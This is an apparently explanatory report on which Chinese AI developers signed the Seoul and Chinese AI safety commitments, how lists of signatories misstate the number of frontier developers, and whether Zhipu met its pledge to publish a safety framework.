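# Chinese AI developers on international and Chinese lists of AI safety commitments

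## The companies, the lists and the idea of counting from them

Two lists show which AI companies have publicly promised to manage the severe risks of their most capable models. On 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments, which were hosting a summit in Seoul, announced that sixteen companies had agreed to the first, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments ("the Seoul commitments"). Zhipu AI was the only Chinese company among them. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese start-ups MiniMax and 01.AI joined on 7 February 2025, according to the regulatory news service MLex (2025). The second list is wholly Chinese and dates from December 2024, when seventeen companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (人工智能安全承诺, "the Chinese commitments") under the AI Industry Alliance, a body that China's industry ministry guides. Moonshot AI, the maker of the Kimi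 models, is on neither list.

Both lists are short and public, which makes them a convenient starting point for counting the world's leading AI developers. However, such a count can miss companies that build leading models but never signed, and it can include signatories that don't build such models.

### What a signature means

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company has no legal duty to make. A company that breaks one damages its reputation but usually suffers no other consequence. A law binds everyone who fits its definitions, and a regulator or court can punish a breach. A licence is a permission that a company needs before it may start an activity, and the authority that grants it can usually take it away.

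The Seoul signatories themselves called their commitments "voluntary", according to the full text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies. Some observers immediately objected. *Seoul Summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI* (2024), a briefing by the law firm Freshfields, mentions the criticism and replies that voluntary pledges have long had a place in governing new technology; several large technology companies had signed a set of White House principles the year before. But a recent example supported the critics. At the first summit in the series, at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four developers had agreed to open their systems to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of them had yet to give the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report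 cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

Voluntary promises are less distinct from official ones in China. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the think tank that announced the Chinese commitments, is under the industry ministry. Singer (2025), in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises*, argues that this backing gives the promises particular weight because Chinese industry initiatives typically follow government priorities closely. A Chinese signatory may therefore feel more pressure than an American one to keep its word, although the promise is not a law.

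How a company comes to be included or excluded matters most for counting. The European Union's AI Act places extra duties on providers whose general-purpose models match or exceed the most advanced ones, and it sets a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) used in training. These duties apply whether or not the provider wants them, while a voluntary list includes only companies that agreed to be on it.

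### Where the frontier begins

The Seoul signatories defined frontier AI as general-purpose AI that handles many kinds of task well and whose abilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Read strictly, this definition covers very few companies, since only a handful of models match the best at any given time. A somewhat wider definition suits a comparison of countries. Under it, a frontier AI developer is a company or laboratory that builds general-purpose AI models matching or approaching the most capable ones of the time, including companies that are a few months behind.

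There is no agreed standard for how close to the frontier a company must be to count, so estimates of the number of such companies differ. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, describes the American frontier as largely a contest among Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, but says dozens of Chinese companies produce competitive models. People who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI wrote, in a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, that they had assumed about 5 to 15 providers worldwide. Thorbecke (2026), in *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, cites a Bloomberg Intelligence figure of nearly 1,000 large language models in China alone, most of which would fail any reasonable test of closeness to the frontier. Legal terms do little to settle the question. American rules have used "dual-use foundation models"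 and European ones "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk", and LawAI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that these terms and "frontier models" are not synonyms.

The boundary also moves, and DeepSeek's risk policy, published on 3 December 2026, allows for this. *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026), a report for the business news service Yicai, describes the policy. In each area of risk, DeepSeek sorts a new model into one of three levels: weaker than the strongest model already available for download, at least as strong as that model but short of the frontier, or at the frontier or beyond. An unchanged model could be in the top level this winter and the bottom one a year later. Similarly, a developer that was at the frontier when it signed a commitment may have since fallen behind but still be a signatory.

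### The Chinese developers and their models

Many Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The weights, or trained parameters, are the numbers set during training that determine how the model behaves. Once the weights are released, the developer loses much of its control over the model, because the safeguards on its own servers do not apply to copies that others run.

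Zhipu AI, which trades abroad as Z.ai, grew out of Tsinghua University in Beijing. According to Yicai's *智谱：GLM-5.4向GLM Coding Plan全量用户开放* (2026), the company opened its newest model, GLM-5.4, to all subscribers of its coding service on 23 November 2026 and said it would release the weights later. *智谱GLM-5.4上线，3万亿参数新模型有望下月推出* (吕, 2026) reports that its managers expect to follow this in December with GLM-5.5, which would have about three trillion parameters, roughly four times as many as the current base model.

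DeepSeek began as a side project of a quantitative hedge fund. In October 2026 it released V4.1-Flash-1017, an update it described as faster and less wordy than the previous version (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). It reportedly plans to train its next-generation model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026).

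Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud computing group, makes the Qwen models. In January 2025, Singer judged one of them, Qwen 2.5, arguably world-class. Alibaba has also backed Moonshot AI, the start-up behind Kimi. Moonshot launched its current flagship, the three-trillion-parameter Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed in early November that the weights were available for download.

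MiniMax and 01.AI, the two start-ups that joined the Seoul list in 2025, build the MiniMax and Yi models. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, makes the Doubao models and Seedance, which Gul counts among the most capable video generators. Tencent, which runs WeChat, makes the Hunyuan models, and the search company Baidu makes Ernie. StepFun, a Shanghai start-up, makes the Step series.

How close these companies come to the American leaders depends on the test. Artificial Analysis, a firm that combines many tests into one index, gave Kimi K3.1 Pro a score of 55 at launch. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, compared this with the American scores that day, which were 58 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and 53 each for Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. No open-weight model had previously scored so high relative to the frontier. Earlier, in June, Zhipu's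 GLM-5.2 became the first Chinese model in the global top three of a major benchmark, according to Shen (2026), in *China’s Zhipu AI sparks new ‘DeepSeek moment’ with cost-effective coding model*.

A test of hacking skill gave a very different result. In July 2026 British and American government testers examined Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro. One benchmark in NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) measures whether a model can turn a given software flaw into a complete working attack. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reported that K3 scored 32.2 per cent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 per cent. The gap may have narrowed since, because *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) says that software security is one of the areas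 in which K3.1 Pro does well.

Analysts mostly measure the gap between Chinese and American models in months. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated three to twelve months in a report that Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026). A Mozilla report estimated four months for open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Sources also disagree about the trend. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, reported a performance gap of about 3 per cent in October, the smallest on record, while Ahmed's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) warned of a lag of up to nine months, partly because of export controls. Eric Xu, Huawei's rotating chairman, has publicly wondered whether Chinese models are advanced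 enough to face the risks that American companies now debate.

These figures measure different things, and a small difference in score can still take months to close, so a lag of some months seems the fairest reading. That is close enough for at least Moonshot and Zhipu to count as frontier AI developers in the wider sense. Of the two, only Moonshot, whose model had the highest Chinese score in that October comparison, signed none of the commitments.

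### Why the lists look like a census

Researchers and officials use the list of signatories anyway, for understandable reasons. The Seoul commitments have "frontier" in their title and apply only to frontier models, so it seems natural to assume that every signatory has one. *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the UK government's official web page, describes the signatories as "leading AI organisations". Using a list that two governments have announced also saves researchers and officials from having to judge for themselves which companies qualify. To compile a list from test results, they would have to choose the tests, set a threshold, defend both choices, and repeat the work after each round of releases.

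Accurate statements in the literature can encourage the habit of counting from the lists. Singer wrote in January 2025 that most of the companies producing powerful generative models had signed at least one of the two sets of commitments. A hurried reader may conclude that the signatories are the powerful developers, but this does not follow, and some powerful developers may not have signed either set. In the same article, Singer names Moonshot as the maker of a reasoning model that competed with OpenAI's o1.

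A company's absence from a list is also weak evidence. The organisers of the Seoul commitments approached Chinese companies before the summit, and Singer cautions that the low turnout did not necessarily come from a lack of interest. Some companies arrived late. The last new names were added to the Seoul list in February 2025. Xiaomi released its first MiMo models only that year, and within twelve months they accounted for nearly a fifth of the traffic on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. The food-delivery company Meituan entered the field in June 2026 with LongCat 2.0, which it trained entirely on Chinese chips and which reached OpenRouter's top three within the month.

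### Measuring the error

To find out how misleading a list of signatories is, we need to compare it with a reference list of developers that someone has drawn up independently of any commitment, for instance from test results. Coverage is the share of developers on the reference list who appear on the list of signatories. Precision is the share of signatories who are frontier AI developers.

Suppose the world has eight frontier AI developers, five in country A and three in country B, and a reference list includes all eight. Six companies, all from country A, sign a pledge. Four are frontier developers, and the other two only sell chatbots that run on other companies' models. Coverage is then 4 out of 8, or 50 per cent, and precision is 4 out of 6, or 67 per cent.

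Someone who counts frontier developers from the pledge will report six instead of eight. The error is worse by country, because they will place all six in country A and none in country B, when A has five and B has three. The pledge covers 80 per cent of the frontier developers in A and none of those in B, but the overall figure of 50 per cent does not show this difference.

The total can even come out right by accident. The three quantities fit together in a simple way:

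number of signatories = number of developers on the reference list × coverage ÷ precision

In the example, the number of names on the pledge is 8 × 0.50 ÷ 0.67, or 6. A correct total would not show that the list is correct. If two more chatbot sellers sign, the pledge will have eight names, which is the true number of frontier developers, but only four of the names will be frontier developers and the other four developers will still be missing.

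Coverage also depends on how "frontier" is defined, and the word is vague. If the compiler of the reference list relaxes the standard and adds four companies, none of which has signed, coverage drops from one half to one third even though no company has signed or withdrawn. A coverage figure therefore means little unless it comes with an explanation of how the reference list was compiled.

Four real companies, Zhipu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot, show three of the possible combinations. METR, an American group that evaluates AI models, names all twenty signatories of the Seoul commitments in its index *Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The UK government's page on those commitments had not changed since February 2025 when checked in June 2026. For the Chinese commitments, the table uses the first list of signatories.

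| Company | Seoul commitments (as of June 2026) | Chinese commitments (as of December 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Signed | Signed |
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Signed |
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Not signed | Signed |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Not signed | Not signed |

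## Zhipu and the Seoul commitments

Zhipu's one Seoul commitment with a deadline was to publish a safety framework before the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. A safety framework sets out which severe risks a developer tests for, what level of risk it will not accept and what it does when a model nears that level. Published accounts have disagreed about whether Zhipu met this commitment.

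### What the signatories promised

The text, which AGORA reproduces, has eight numbered paragraphs under three headings, called "outcomes". The first five paragraphs are under Outcome 1, which concerns risk management.

Under paragraph I, companies agree to assess the risks of their frontier models throughout each model's life, including before release and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They consider what the model can do, where people will use it and how well the safeguards work. Where appropriate, they also consider outside tests, such as those by independent evaluators or their own governments.

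Paragraph II requires each company to set thresholds at which a severe risk would become intolerable unless reduced, and to monitor how close its models come to them. The company must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations that would cross them. A threshold can be based on a model's abilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place or how the company releases the model, but it should be possible to tell whether a model has crossed it.

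In paragraph III, companies commit to explaining how they will choose and apply safeguards, such as changing a model's behaviour or protecting unreleased weights from theft. Under paragraph IV, a company whose model reaches a threshold may continue to develop and release it only if the company judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, the company will not develop or deploy the model at all. In paragraph V, companies promise to keep investing in these measures.

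A company might decide that it will not accept a model that enables someone with no training in biology to make a known pathogen. If tests show that a new model comes close, the company may still release it if filters and other safeguards bring the risk back down. If nothing works, it has to stop. Reducing the risk is harder for a company that publishes its weights, as Zhipu usually does. The Seoul text mentions security only for unreleased weights and contains no separate rule for open releases.

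The UK government put the promise to halt near the top of its announcement. That promise depends entirely on paragraph II, under which each company sets its own thresholds. If a company doesn't publish its thresholds, nobody can show that it has crossed one.

Outcome 2, on accountability, has only one paragraph, VI, in which companies agree to set up internal rules for keeping the earlier promises, assign roles and responsibilities, and provide enough resources. Outcome 3, on transparency, has two. In paragraph VII, companies agree to tell the public how they are carrying out the commitments, except where this would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. They should still share those details with trusted parties, including their home governments. In paragraph VIII, they agree to explain how outsiders are involved, if at all, in assessing their models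 and checking their compliance.

A company's "home government" is the government of the country where it has its headquarters, which for Zhipu is China. Zhipu could keep all its commitments without telling the British and South Korean governments anything it doesn't tell the public. The published framework is therefore the main thing for a reader outside China to check.

The signatories also affirmed good practices, including red-teaming (attacking one's own models to find weaknesses), encouraging outsiders to report flaws, helping users recognise AI-generated audio and video, and publishing what a model can and cannot do. None of these practices has a deadline. Companies may change their approach as the science develops if they announce the change and give their reasons.

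### Who signed

The table groups signatories by the country of their headquarters. Google and its London-based laboratory, Google DeepMind, signed together and are counted as one American company.

| Country | Signed by 21 May 2024 | Added on 7 February 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI | Magic, Nvidia | 11 |
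| China | Zhipu AI | MiniMax, 01.AI | 3 |
| South Korea | Naver, Samsung Electronics | | 2 |
| United Arab Emirates | G42, Technology Innovation Institute | | 2 |
| Canada | Cohere | | 1 |
| France | Mistral AI | | 1 |
| **All** | **16** | **4** | **20** |

The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) described the original sixteen as "the most significant AI technology companies around the world" and noted that they included companies from both the US and China. Nine were American and only one, Zhipu, was Chinese. Zhipu was not the obvious company to represent China, as Singer ranked it third among the country's providers of language models to businesses.

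Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, said in the announcement that it was imperative to develop robust safety measures that align AI with human values. Several other Chinese figures welcomed the commitments. Yi Zeng, a Beijing researcher who directs the Center for Long-term AI, said that companies should act on the commitments, not only support them in principle, and that different companies' thresholds needed to be compatible.

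The list gained four names on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit, raising China's share from 6 per cent to 15 per cent. The UK government did little to publicise the change. MLex found the new names in an update to the official document, and the UK technology ministry did not respond to its questions. Many accounts of the commitments omit this update and report only one Chinese company out of sixteen.

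Singer's article appeared ten days before the update, so its figure of one Chinese company was right at the time. *New Report from The Midas Project Finds AI Companies Fell Short* (2025), a press release in the Journal of Cyber Policy, still referred to sixteen signatories on 19 February, after the update.

The UK government's page had not changed again by June 2026. In its 2026 index, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, dates the last update to "Feb 2026", which is probably a mistake for February 2025.

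According to MLex, both Alibaba and Tencent had invested in MiniMax, and Tencent and companies in the Alibaba group had invested in Zhipu. Neither Alibaba nor Tencent signed the Seoul commitments itself, and investing in a signatory does not commit them to anything regarding their own models.

### Why so few Chinese companies signed

The organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, so a lack of invitations does not seem to explain why the others did not sign. Singer does not name the companies or report what they answered. The other explanations are therefore inferred from circumstances, not from any company's own account of its reasons.

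According to Singer, China likes to establish an idea at home before accepting it abroad. In 2023 the Chinese government launched its Global AI Governance Initiative two weeks before it signed the Bletchley Declaration, the statement from the first AI summit. Singer sees the Chinese commitments of December 2024 as part of the same pattern, since they resemble the Seoul text and share some of its wording.

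If this is right, we would expect companies to sign at home first and then join the Seoul list. 01.AI appears among the first signatories in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* and joined the Seoul list two months later, but Zhipu signed in the opposite order. Sixteen companies signed the Chinese text without having signed in Seoul, and at most two of them had joined the Seoul list by June 2026. The preference for domestic roots could explain why companies hesitated in May 2024, but not why most of them stayed away once a Chinese version existed. Perhaps the Chinese version made the Seoul list less attractive, because a company that had made a promise with the industry ministry's backing had less to gain from making a similar one to foreign governments.

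Another possibility is that red lines looked too restrictive. The Seoul commitments centre on red lines, which are levels of risk or capability beyond which a developer says it will not build or release a model. Singer notes that the Chinese government wanted to show that it was embracing AI and was worried about the lasting effects of its earlier crackdown on technology companies. Singer offers this as a possible reason why the Chinese text differs from the Seoul text. It could also explain why companies declined to sign in Seoul, though Singer does not suggest this.

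The evidence for it is mixed. The Chinese commitments do put less emphasis on red lines, but influential Chinese institutions endorsed something similar soon afterwards. In February 2025 a group of them launched the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), China's counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* (Elmgren, Singer and Guest, 2025) reports that its founding document called for early-warning thresholds for AI systems that could pose catastrophic or existential risks. Signing in Seoul also turned out to require very little of companies, since one that set no red lines stayed on the list, though companies may not have known this in May 2024.

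DeepSeek was also not yet famous. Singer still called it "previously little-known" in January 2025, so the organisers may not have thought of it eight months earlier. This explains at most DeepSeek's absence, because anyone compiling a list of Chinese AI companies in 2024 would have thought of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent.

Finally, the Chinese government took part in the summit but did not sign the second day's ministerial statement, which the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* announced. This is at most a sign of official caution, which might have influenced Chinese companies because they pay close attention to their government. But the two host governments had announced the companies' commitments the day before, and Zhipu had signed them.

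A preference for commitments that originated in China seems the best supported of these explanations, because it has a precedent and at least one company behaved as it predicts. But it explains the timing of the Chinese commitments better than it explains why most Chinese companies are still missing from the Seoul list.

### Whether Zhipu published a framework

In October 2025, Elmgren and colleagues wrote that none of the Chinese companies that had signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them. A month later, however, an indicator from the Future of Life Institute listed Zhipu as a signatory whose safety framework had been published and was being implemented.

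The full report of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) shows that the indicator repeated Zhipu's own answer to a questionnaire the Institute sent to companies. In a multiple-choice question on the status of its safety framework, Zhipu chose "Published & Implementation in progress". But the Institute also looked for the frameworks themselves. The sheets it prepared for its expert graders gave the same entry for Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba, "No safety framework publicly found". Its recommendations to Zhipu included making the full framework public.

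Zhipu gave its next answer for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which used evidence collected up to 3 June 2026. The company chose the option that no official framework had been published yet, and the Institute changed its indicator to match. Zhipu could have withdrawn an earlier framework, but there is no trace of one, and the word "yet" suggests that it had never published one.

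Elmgren and colleagues were therefore right, and the November indicator was wrong. Zhipu has no framework document that could be dated or compared with the Seoul text. By 3 June 2026, the framework was almost sixteen months late.

It is unclear why Zhipu gave the earlier answer. Someone may have misread the question or had an internal document in mind. The answer may also have raised the company's grade. In the 2025 index, the expert panel gave Zhipu a D− for its safety framework and gave DeepSeek and Alibaba an F, although the Institute had found no framework from any of the three.

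### What Zhipu has disclosed instead

Zhipu has disclosed some of what a framework would contain, mostly in its answers to the Institute. The table compares these disclosures with the Seoul text. The answers date from 2026 unless the table gives another year.

| Seoul commitment | What Zhipu has disclosed |
|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework by the Paris summit | No framework by 3 June 2026 |
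| Assess risks before release, with outside tests where appropriate (I) | It released the same version of its flagship model that went through the final safety tests. In 2025 it said outside evaluators could publish their findings without its approval. |
| Set thresholds and explain them (II) | No published thresholds |
| Set out what happens when a model reaches a threshold (IV) | A written policy of notifying the regulator if a model exceeds the company's limit for unacceptable risk. It has tested its ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. |
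| Assign roles and resources (VI) | A "Safety Center" with more than ten technical staff, who work on the immediate safety of products |
| Inform the public (VII) | Answers to the Institute's questionnaires in 2025 and 2026. It has an internal plan for keeping advanced AI under control but has not published it. |

The Institute called Zhipu more transparent than its Chinese peers, and neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba answered the questionnaire in either year. Zhipu's policy of notifying the regulator fits the Seoul text, which allows companies to share sensitive details with their home governments. OpenAI told the Institute that it had no written requirement to notify any outside body in such a case.

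But the most important part, the level of risk that Zhipu considers unacceptable, is missing. The policy applies when a model exceeds that level, which suggests that Zhipu has one in mind, but outsiders who don't know what it is cannot tell whether GLM-5 or any later model has come near it. Returning to an earlier model is also of limited use for a company that releases its weights, because doing so does not affect copies that people have already downloaded.

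These are also Zhipu's own statements, and its 2025 answer about the framework is a reason to be careful with the rest. The 2026 panel gave the company Fs for risk assessment and for governance and accountability, and a D− for its safety framework. The Institute attributed Zhipu's rating largely to Chinese regulation rather than to any safety leadership by the company.

Zhipu said it kept its plan for controlling advanced AI internal because the field is developing rapidly and much about the possible solutions is still uncertain. The same reasoning might explain the missing framework. It is not a good excuse, because the signatories expected the science to change and allowed companies to revise their approaches as long as they explained why.

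Zhipu could have made a better defence, which it did not use in its answer to the Institute. It could argue that in February 2025 it had no model matching the most advanced ones, and so none that met the definition of frontier AI. On a strict reading this has some force. But the signatories undertook to publish a framework by a fixed date, and the text makes no explicit exception for companies that had fallen behind. Naver and G42 both published frameworks, though few people would have placed either company at the frontier. GLM-5.2's benchmark results in June 2026 have also weakened the argument.

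Being Chinese does not seem to prevent an organisation from publishing such a document either. In July 2025, the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing social enterprise Concordia AI published a detailed framework for managing the risks of frontier AI, though neither had signed in Seoul. The laboratory also published test results for a range of Chinese and foreign models, according to Elmgren and colleagues.

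Peng Zhang has also signed a much more demanding proposal, an October 2025 open letter calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. Of the nine companies in the 2026 index, Zhipu was the only one whose chief executive had signed the letter. His signature may well reflect sincere concern, but it does not show what Zhipu would do if one of its own models turned out to be dangerous.

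### MiniMax, 01.AI and the other late frameworks

There is less evidence for MiniMax and 01.AI, and it extends only to December 2025. That month, METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) listed twelve companies with published frameworks, and neither company was among them. Elmgren and colleagues had reached the same conclusion two months earlier. The Future of Life Institute does not grade either company, so there is no questionnaire answer to compare with the public record.

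Both companies joined three days before the deadline, so it would be unreasonable to blame them for missing it. Ten months later, joining late was no longer much of an excuse. METR's list includes frameworks from Nvidia and Magic, which joined on the same day as they did.

Going by METR's list, eight of the twenty signatories had no published framework in December 2025: the three Chinese companies, IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics and the Technology Innovation Institute. Twelve of the seventeen non-Chinese signatories had published one. The difference is clear, but three companies are too few to support general conclusions about Chinese developers.

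Publishing a framework does not by itself fulfil the commitments. METR found that nine of the twelve frameworks contained thresholds for dangerous capabilities and only eight set out conditions for halting a model's development. In February 2025 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had concluded that most of the original signatories, including Meta and xAI, fell short of some part of their commitments. Even a weak framework gives outsiders something to criticise, but Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI had not published one.

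### The US Entity List

In January 2025, shortly before the Paris summit, the US government added Zhipu to its Entity List, a trade blacklist. The notice appeared in the Federal Register on 16 January. The US government generally justifies such listings by citing an organisation's connections with foreign military activity. According to the Future of Life Institute, Zhipu denies having military ties.

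Zhipu remained a signatory after the US government blacklisted it. When the UK government updated the list of signatories three weeks later, it kept Zhipu and added four companies, including the American chipmaker Nvidia. The Institute still recorded Zhipu as a signatory in 2026.

There was no obvious reason for the listing to change this. The UK and South Korea announced the commitments and the UK maintains the list, so the decision was not up to the US government. The Seoul text also has no procedure for suspending or removing a signatory, whether for being sanctioned by another country or for breaking the commitments.

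The listing could still make some of the promises harder for Zhipu to keep. Elmgren and colleagues discuss the similar case of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a research institute that the US government listed in March 2025. Organisations under American jurisdiction are not allowed to trade with a listed body or transfer technology to it. Non-commercial contact remains legal, but the boundary is not entirely clear on a technical subject such as AI, and cautious people may avoid contact altogether. This could discourage American evaluators from testing Zhipu's models or American developers from sharing information about threats with the company. The Seoul signatories had promised to work towards both outside testing and information sharing.

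The restriction would not have stopped Zhipu from writing its own thresholds and publishing them on its website. Mistral AI, which faced no such restriction, also had no published framework in June 2026.

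## The Chinese commitments of December 2024 and their 2025 revision

Seven months after Seoul, Zhipu made a second set of safety commitments, alongside sixteen other Chinese companies. These commitments have no deadline and do not require signatories to publish a safety framework. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China #19* dates the signing to 24 December 2024. AGORA's entry gives 1 December, which is probably a placeholder for the month.

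### The organisers

The AI Industry Alliance (AIIA), which launched the commitments, was founded in October 2017 by a group of institutions led by CAICT, the think tank under China's industry ministry. By mid-2019 the alliance had more than 250 ordinary members, more than 125 council members and 29 vice-chairs, including Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and the security company 360. New America's *Translation: Chinese AI Alliance Drafts Self-Discipline 'Joint Pledge'* (2019) describes the alliance as "pseudo-official".

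CAICT acts as the alliance's secretariat, and Yu Xiaohui was both president of CAICT and secretary-general of the alliance in July 2025, according to CAICT's *中国人工智能安全承诺框架* (2025), which announced that year's revision of the commitments. Elmgren and colleagues go further and call the alliance a part of CAICT. Companies therefore made their promises to an industry body, but the people who would later ask about those promises worked for an institution under a ministry.

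CAICT asked signatories to provide details by 15 March 2025 of how they were carrying out the commitments, including the structure of their safety teams and the datasets they used for safety tests. It also encouraged companies to share their methods for evaluating risk, and pointed to the American frameworks, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. Concordia AI took this as a sign that CAICT was serious about implementation, although the commitments have no binding enforcement.

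### What an earlier pledge led to

The alliance had already drafted a similar "joint pledge" on self-discipline in the AI industry, which it published on 31 May 2019 for a month of comments. Most of its eighteen articles are general. Signatories would protect privacy, avoid discrimination, carry out ethical reviews, be able to explain an AI system's decisions and make sure that people could promptly take over from it.

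China's rules on recommendation algorithms, which choose what people see in a news or video feed, took effect in March 2022, and its rules on deepfakes took effect in January 2023. Singer traces both to recommendations and the joint pledge that the alliance's working groups produced in 2019 and 2020 under CAICT officials. On this view, an AIIA pledge is an early sign of what the government may later require.

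The draft only modestly supports this view. It mentions neither recommendation algorithms nor deepfakes, and its articles on explaining decisions and avoiding discrimination are general enough to have preceded almost any AI regulation. The working groups' recommendations are a more plausible link to later regulation. Even if Singer is right about them, the 2019 pledge is a single precedent, and the December 2024 commitments may never become law.

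However, some of the commitments' content is already moving into technical standards. According to CAICT's *人工智能安全治理研究报告* (2026), a report on AI safety governance in industry, CAICT is leading work on an industry standard for managing the risks of AI systems, with requirements for a company's organisation, procedures and risk controls. The first of the six commitments covers much the same topics. In March 2025, the industry ministry's committee on AI standards also published a draft plan for a wider set of safety standards, which it hoped to complete in two to three years.

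### The six commitments

The Chinese title uses the word 安全, which means both "safety" and "security". This helps explain why a text known in English as a set of safety commitments has so much about protecting data and computer networks. The full text appears in the China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024).

**Commitment I** concerns organisation. A company appoints someone to be responsible for AI safety, sets up specialised teams to assess risks, and manages those risks throughout development and deployment. It also adopts "appropriate" safety measures for open-source projects and sets "realistic safety risk baselines".

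The text does not define a baseline, but CAICT's 2026 report gives some idea of what the organisers have in mind. Its example of a company setting limits for its products is Alibaba, which has set requirements for them on personal information, content, model security and intellectual property. For frontier risks, CAICT says a company should decide how much risk it is willing to accept, which is close to the Seoul idea of a threshold, but its example there is OpenAI. CAICT evidently understands and recommends thresholds, but the commitments it drafted do not require any.

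A company could set a baseline under which its chatbot must refuse at least 95 per cent of a standard set of forbidden questions. A model could comfortably meet this minimum product standard and still exceed a Seoul threshold, which is a limit on danger.

**Commitment II** requires companies to red-team a model before releasing or updating it. For large models, the tests should concentrate on general understanding, reasoning and decision-making, and on performance in industry, education, healthcare, finance and law. The main concern is whether people can rely on a model at work. This is reasonable, since CAICT's own tests found that language models made things up in more than 10 per cent of answers, and models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30 per cent. But a model that gives sound legal and medical advice could still help someone planning a cyberattack.

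The alliance also has a safety benchmark, which CAICT launched with more than thirty organisations. It uses over twenty attack methods and more than a million test items, covering "bottom lines and red lines", data security and social ethics. These "red lines" are limits that a model's output must respect to comply with the rules, not capability levels at which a developer promises to stop. A Chinese document that mentions red lines may therefore have little in common with the Seoul commitments.

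**Commitment III** covers data. Companies watch for data poisoning, which is tampering with training data to change a model's behaviour. They encrypt the data they handle when running their services, restrict access to it, and prevent models from revealing trade secrets, private information or users' uploaded files.

Under **Commitment IV**, companies monitor the hardware and software on which AI systems run, regularly carry out simulated attacks, and prepare an emergency plan that assigns responsibilities. CAICT's report gives two signatories as examples. iFlytek audits the code of its training platform and looks for ways to break into it, and a Tencent laboratory has built a tool that checks thirty kinds of AI component for known flaws.

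Such measures protect a developer's own systems, but open-weight models mostly run on other people's systems. CAICT describes a case involving Ollama, a popular tool for running models privately. When people used it to run DeepSeek's models, it left a network port open by default and required no password, so strangers could reach the service. Full compliance with Commitment IV by DeepSeek would not have prevented this.

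Under **Commitment V**, on transparency, companies disclose how they govern safety and clearly describe a model's capabilities, suitable uses and limitations. They can warn the public of risks through model documentation or service agreements, so a few paragraphs in a user agreement might be enough.

**Commitment VI** covers research on frontier safety. Companies commit to studying the risks of new applications, including bias, discrimination and "uncontrollable elements" in AI agents and in embodied AI, such as robots. They also commit to sharing their findings with the public and developing AI that helps with pressing social problems. Of the six commitments, only this one comes close to the worry that people could lose control of an AI system, and it commits companies to studying the problem but not to stopping at any particular point.

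### Comparison with the Seoul text

The table compares the two texts by subject. Roman numerals refer to commitments in the Chinese text and paragraphs in the Seoul text. "Good practice" refers to the Seoul text's unnumbered list.

| Subject | Chinese commitments (December 2024) | Seoul commitments (May 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | AI models in general, with extra tests for large models (II) | Frontier models only |
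| Responsibility within the company | A named leader and specialised teams (I) | Internal rules, assigned roles and enough resources (VI) |
| Risk assessment | Throughout development and deployment (I) | Throughout a model's life, including before release and, as appropriate, before training (I) |
| Limits on risk | "Realistic" baselines (I) | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with reasons and examples (II) |
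| Response when a model reaches a limit | Procedures for identifying and reducing risks (I) | Reduce the risk below the threshold, or do not develop or deploy the model (III, IV) |
| Red-teaming | Before each release or update (II) | Good practice |
| Outside testing | No specific promise | Consider outside tests where appropriate (I) and explain any role that outsiders have (VIII) |
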